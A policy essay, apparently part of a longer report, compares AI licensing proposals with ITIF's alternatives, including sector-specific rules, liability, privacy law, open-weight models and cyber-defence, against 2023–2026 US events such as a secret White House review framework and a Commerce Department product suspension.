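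Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the AI review framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Discretion, delay and the missing statute

Conner calls the result de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence although no law calls it one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used the same phrase in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* and expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer is a libertarian and Conner works for a liberal think tank, so the complaint isn't confined to people who dislike regulation.

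They have good evidence that officials had too much discretion. The Commerce Department stopped a product already available, cited no published standard that it had failed, and reversed itself in less than three weeks. Thierer suspected a political motive, saying in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", a company that had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate, but outsiders have little basis for deciding without published reasons.

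The delays were shorter than many critics of licensing had feared. Anthropic lost 18 days and OpenAI waited about 12 for its broad launch. Companies of their size can survive such delays, but a start-up with a single product might not. Uncertainty may do more harm than the delays, since the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns developers that the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

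The June controls don't fit the prediction that government control would protect incumbents, because they hit one of the leading companies. The August framework fits it better. Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and Semafor reported concern that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Yet the exemption for open-weight models could also help developers trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Nolan found people in the industry who instead expected customers to move to closed models because these looked "government-approved". It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

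All of this happened without a licensing law from Congress. Such a law could require published tests, a deadline for each decision and written reasons for a refusal, and it could let a company appeal to a court. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. By late June, some in the industry had begun "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The events of 2026 therefore support the case for a proper licensing law about as much as the case against any licensing.

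A law would limit officials only where Congress wrote limits into it. A regulator with as much freedom as Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework allowed could have treated Anthropic much as the Commerce Department did.

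## What did ITIF propose instead of licences?

In his "Ten Principles" of February 2023, Castro told policymakers to consider alternatives to regulation first, such as industry codes of practice, because companies can usually revise their own rules faster than legislators can revise laws. The principles were for cases where policymakers decided they needed a law anyway.

### The ten principles

Five of the principles have little to do with licensing. Under these, lawmakers should let AI do whatever a person may lawfully do, address a whole problem rather than only AI's part in it, and define AI narrowly enough to exclude ordinary spreadsheets. They should also make sure a rule's benefits exceed its costs, including the delay or loss of useful products, and choose the most efficient rule that achieves the goal. The other five principles are to regulate performance rather than process, regulate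 sectors rather than technologies, enforce existing rules, treat firms equally and seek expertise.

Castro uses credit scoring to illustrate his preference for regulating performance rather than method. A regulator could order lenders to train their models on diverse data. Castro would instead have lenders show that a model assesses risk accurately for every group that discrimination law protects, and let them work out how. Much of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would not satisfy this principle, because the senators asked for company procedures such as risk management programmes. Altman's version would do better, because a licence that depended on tests of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, for example, would regulate what the model does.

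Castro wanted narrow rules for particular applications, set by regulators who know the industry. He compared AI to a knife, which carries different risks in the hands of a chef, a soldier and a surgeon. American workplace rules treat scalpels, kitchen knives and the blades on power tools separately. A licence for frontier models would conflict with this sector-by-sector approach because it would apply regardless of how the models were used.

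He thought many applications needed no new rule. A lender, for example, must obey fair lending law whether a person or a program assesses the loan. He therefore wanted agencies to explain in advance how they would apply the laws they already enforce, and to act against companies that break them. He also argued that if a rule costs too much for small companies, legislators should reduce the cost for everyone, because consumers who need the rule's protection also need it when they buy from small companies.

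Castro's advice on expertise comes closest to a substitute for a licence. He pointed to regulatory sandboxes, in which an agency temporarily exempts a company from specific rules so that it can bring a new product to market. In return, the company gives the agency detailed information about its operations, which officials use to write permanent rules. A licensing agency would want similar information, but before the product went on sale. Castro also pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that independently tests how accurate facial recognition systems are but has no power to forbid their sale.

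The paper's one complaint about licences concerns those for professionals, not AI developers. Castro objected that state bars and medical boards are made up of professionals who may not want to compete with AI, and that these bodies can keep out AI services that perform as well as a licensed person. Other critics later made a similar argument against Altman's plan.

### Accountability, privacy and liability

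In her statement on the day of the hearing, the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), Omaar listed four things Congress could do instead of creating a licensing agency. It could pass bills on algorithmic accountability, create a national privacy framework, give federal regulators more technical expertise, and tell agencies to develop AI strategies for their own sectors. She did not go into detail. Two days later, ITIF's *The One Big Problem Washington Faces on AI* (2023) included her argument that the sector-specific approach was the way to keep regulation "flexible, responsive, and adaptable to emerging risks".

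In his briefing to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 8 November, Castro (2023) described algorithmic accountability as a duty on the operators of AI systems. Operators should have controls that let them check that a system works as they intend, and find and correct harmful results. For example, if a hospital used a model to decide which patients to see first and a patient came to harm, a regulator would ask whether the hospital had taken reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. A hospital that had never considered those risks would face a heavier penalty than one that had acted in good faith.

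Hawley had suggested lawsuits as an alternative to a new agency. Castro's liability proposal would largely spare the developers whom Altman wanted to license, because Castro thought operators make the decisions that affect other people most. A company that runs its own model as a public chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both developer and operator, so it would still be exposed to liability. But Castro also wanted Congress to amend Section 230 to shield online services from liability for content they generate automatically from other people's information. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an explicit statement that Section 230 does not cover AI.

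The rest of the briefing covered privacy, the forum's other subject. Castro wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law that would apply whether or not a company used AI, give people rights such as opting out of data collection, and override state laws. Companies would have to disclose whether they made personal data available to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. He also asked for a single national rule on reporting data breaches, since every state has its own. Finally, he wanted laws against sharing intimate images without consent to cover faked images.

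One of ITIF's proposals was for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to work with NIST on performance standards that facial recognition technology must meet before agencies buy it with federal money. The standards would include error rates by age, race and gender. A company whose product failed could not sell it to the government but could still sell it to other customers.

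These proposals are sensible answers to the harms Castro was discussing, but they do very little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the kind of danger Altman had given as a reason for a licence.

### Leaving open-weight models alone

In March 2024, the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, advised the department not to restrict them. He said officials should ask how much an open model adds to existing risks. It makes little sense, for example, to treat a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb differently from a search engine that finds the same instructions. He wanted oversight and research to focus on cases where open models make people significantly better at tasks that pose serious security risks.

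Even then, he thought the best response might be something other than restricting the technology. When the bank robber John Dillinger used getaway cars, the government set up the FBI and gave the police more resources, but didn't ban cars. Licensing drivers is consistent with Castro's preference for regulating the person who uses a technology.

Castro's main precedent was US export controls on encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and the US government investigated him for breaking the controls before dropping the case. Castro concluded that the controls failed to keep encryption from criminals, made law-abiding Americans less secure and hurt American businesses. He expected restrictions on open models to fail in the same way, with China and other countries supplying the models instead.

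The history supports Castro's view that software anyone can copy is hard to control. It is weaker evidence that releasing the software is safe, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as readily as defenders.

Castro also wrote that there was "no evidence" that models above certain computing thresholds posed novel risks, and cited research suggesting that sudden jumps in ability were less likely than people had thought. Two years later he warned of an urgent threat from models' hacking abilities. His warning supports thresholds based on ability, though not necessarily those based on computing power.

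### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Castro argued in The Dispatch against calls to ban superintelligent AI. According to ITIF, he wanted "strong oversight" instead, with incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Blumenthal and Hawley had included both in their framework, so Castro's disagreement with them is mostly about whether a company should need a licence.

The following March, the White House sent Congress recommendations for AI legislation. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro welcomed them, especially the proposal to override burdensome state AI laws. He wanted a light national framework that left states free to enforce laws that apply to everyone. But some states already require reports and audits from frontier developers, and if Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, there would be less of the monitoring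 and auditing he had called for three months earlier.

On 2 October 2026 Castro addressed antitrust law as an obstacle to companies working together on safety, since it restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that it may deter AI companies from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. According to ITIF's summary, Castro believes that developing common safety standards does not in itself undermine competition, and that companies should be free to compete vigorously while cooperating against serious risks.

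Hanley and Rao (2026) were more suspicious, calling the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Agreeing on a shared test for hacking ability would still leave the companies free to race each other to market, but agreeing on when to release their models would reduce that competition.

Later that month, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading companies as a path towards self-regulation. The document resembles the industry codes that Castro had preferred in 2023. It also lets incumbents help write their own rules, so the worry about capture applies here too, although a voluntary code can't legally keep a competitor out.

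In his November article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro turned these ideas into a political programme and described two possible alliances in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might agree on pauses in AI development, bans on new data centres and heavy taxes on AI companies. The partnership between Blumenthal and Hawley looks like an early example of this alliance. Castro preferred an alliance of pragmatists from both parties, who would spend more federal money on AI safety research, support the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at NIST, and make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs. They would also speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport, and help workers move into more productive jobs.

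Castro had wanted much of this in 2023. He still favoured rules aimed at particular harms and opposed broad limits on developing models. ITIF was also still pressing for a federal privacy law. In April 2026, its *News Room* listed a statement from Castro under a headline welcoming the SECURE Data Act, a House privacy bill.

The larger change is in which dangers he discusses and who he thinks should deal with them. In 2023 he wrote mostly about credit scoring, privacy and chatbots, and expected operators to manage the risks. By 2026 he wanted governments and companies to test models for dangerous abilities, which means examining the technology itself before anyone knows which sector will use it. Testing is not regulation, so this doesn't contradict his principle of regulating by sector, but he has accepted that looking at each sector separately is not enough.

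### A model that makes cyberattacks easier

Suppose a company trains a model that finds 400 unknown flaws in software used by hospitals, banks and power companies, and can write a working attack for each. The software's makers can repair the flaws at a steady rate over 90 days.

Under a licensing regime, the developer would have to apply for a licence before release. The agency would study the company's test results and probably run its own tests, for instance by giving the model programs with flaws known only to the testers. If the model did too well, the agency could refuse the licence or attach conditions. It might let the software makers use the model at once but make it illegal for the developer to release it to the public for 90 days.

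Under ITIF's measures, a company could ask CAISI to test its model and could give defenders early access, but it would not have to wait for a licence. The measures would focus on repairing vulnerable software. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) argued that Washington had concentrated on protecting AI systems themselves and urgently needed to prepare for attackers who use AI against everything else. It called for government, industry and infrastructure operators to coordinate in using AI for defence. Castro went further in May, when ITIF (2026) opposed new controls on AI systems, saying that "the only solution is for American companies to use AI capabilities for cyber-defense".

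Companies can hold back a model without a licensing law, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the access they voluntarily give government agencies can be patchy. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access to the preview version, but CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks, did not.

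If the developer in the example chose to wait 90 days, ITIF's measures would work about as well as a licence. But if a rival were about to launch something similar, the developer might release its model after 14 days. The software makers would have repaired only about 62 of the flaws by then, leaving about 338 for attackers to use.

After the release, incident monitoring would help officials spot the attacks and warn other targets. Regulators could press banks and hospitals to install the repairs, and auditors could look for weaknesses in high-risk systems. Courts could punish careless operators, but the operator in an attack may be a criminal in another country whom nobody can identify or sue. The developer could at least close the attackers' accounts, unless the model was open-weight.

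If a foreign developer published a similar open-weight model on day 30, the American licensing agency could do nothing about it, and repairs would be the only protection left. An agency that refused all access to a model would also keep it from the people trying to fix the software. The defence programme is therefore worth having with or without a licence, though a licence can add time when the developer is unwilling to give it.

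### Harm that nobody can undo

Companies can recover from many cyberattacks by repairing their systems and restoring their data, but measures that take effect only after the harm would come too late for people killed in a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

Liability is supposed to give companies a reason to prevent harm. Castro told the Senate forum that it makes businesses account for the costs of the harm they cause. But a company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. Under Castro's proposal, a developer that let others run its model might not even be the main target of the lawsuit.

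In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) also doubted that enforcement after the fact is enough. If it were, there would be little need for the many organisations that set standards in advance for things such as building materials and electrical products.

ITIF's best answer is that some of its measures, such as testing and better containment, take effect before any harm occurs. In his September 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro added that a more capable model might be better at recognising dangerous actions, following constraints and detecting attacks. Stronger defences also work against models that no American agency could license.

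That is a good answer for cyberattacks, since a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer than sending out a software update. Testing also protects people only if someone acts on a bad result, and Castro does not appear to have proposed giving anyone the power to stop a release when a model fails.

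Castro's own principles are compatible with letting a regulator order unsafe models off the market. In 2023 he wrote that performance measures could help governments set minimum requirements. Congress could make a minimum safety standard binding without requiring a licence. A company could then release a model without asking permission, but the regulator could order it withdrawn if it failed the standard. The order would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
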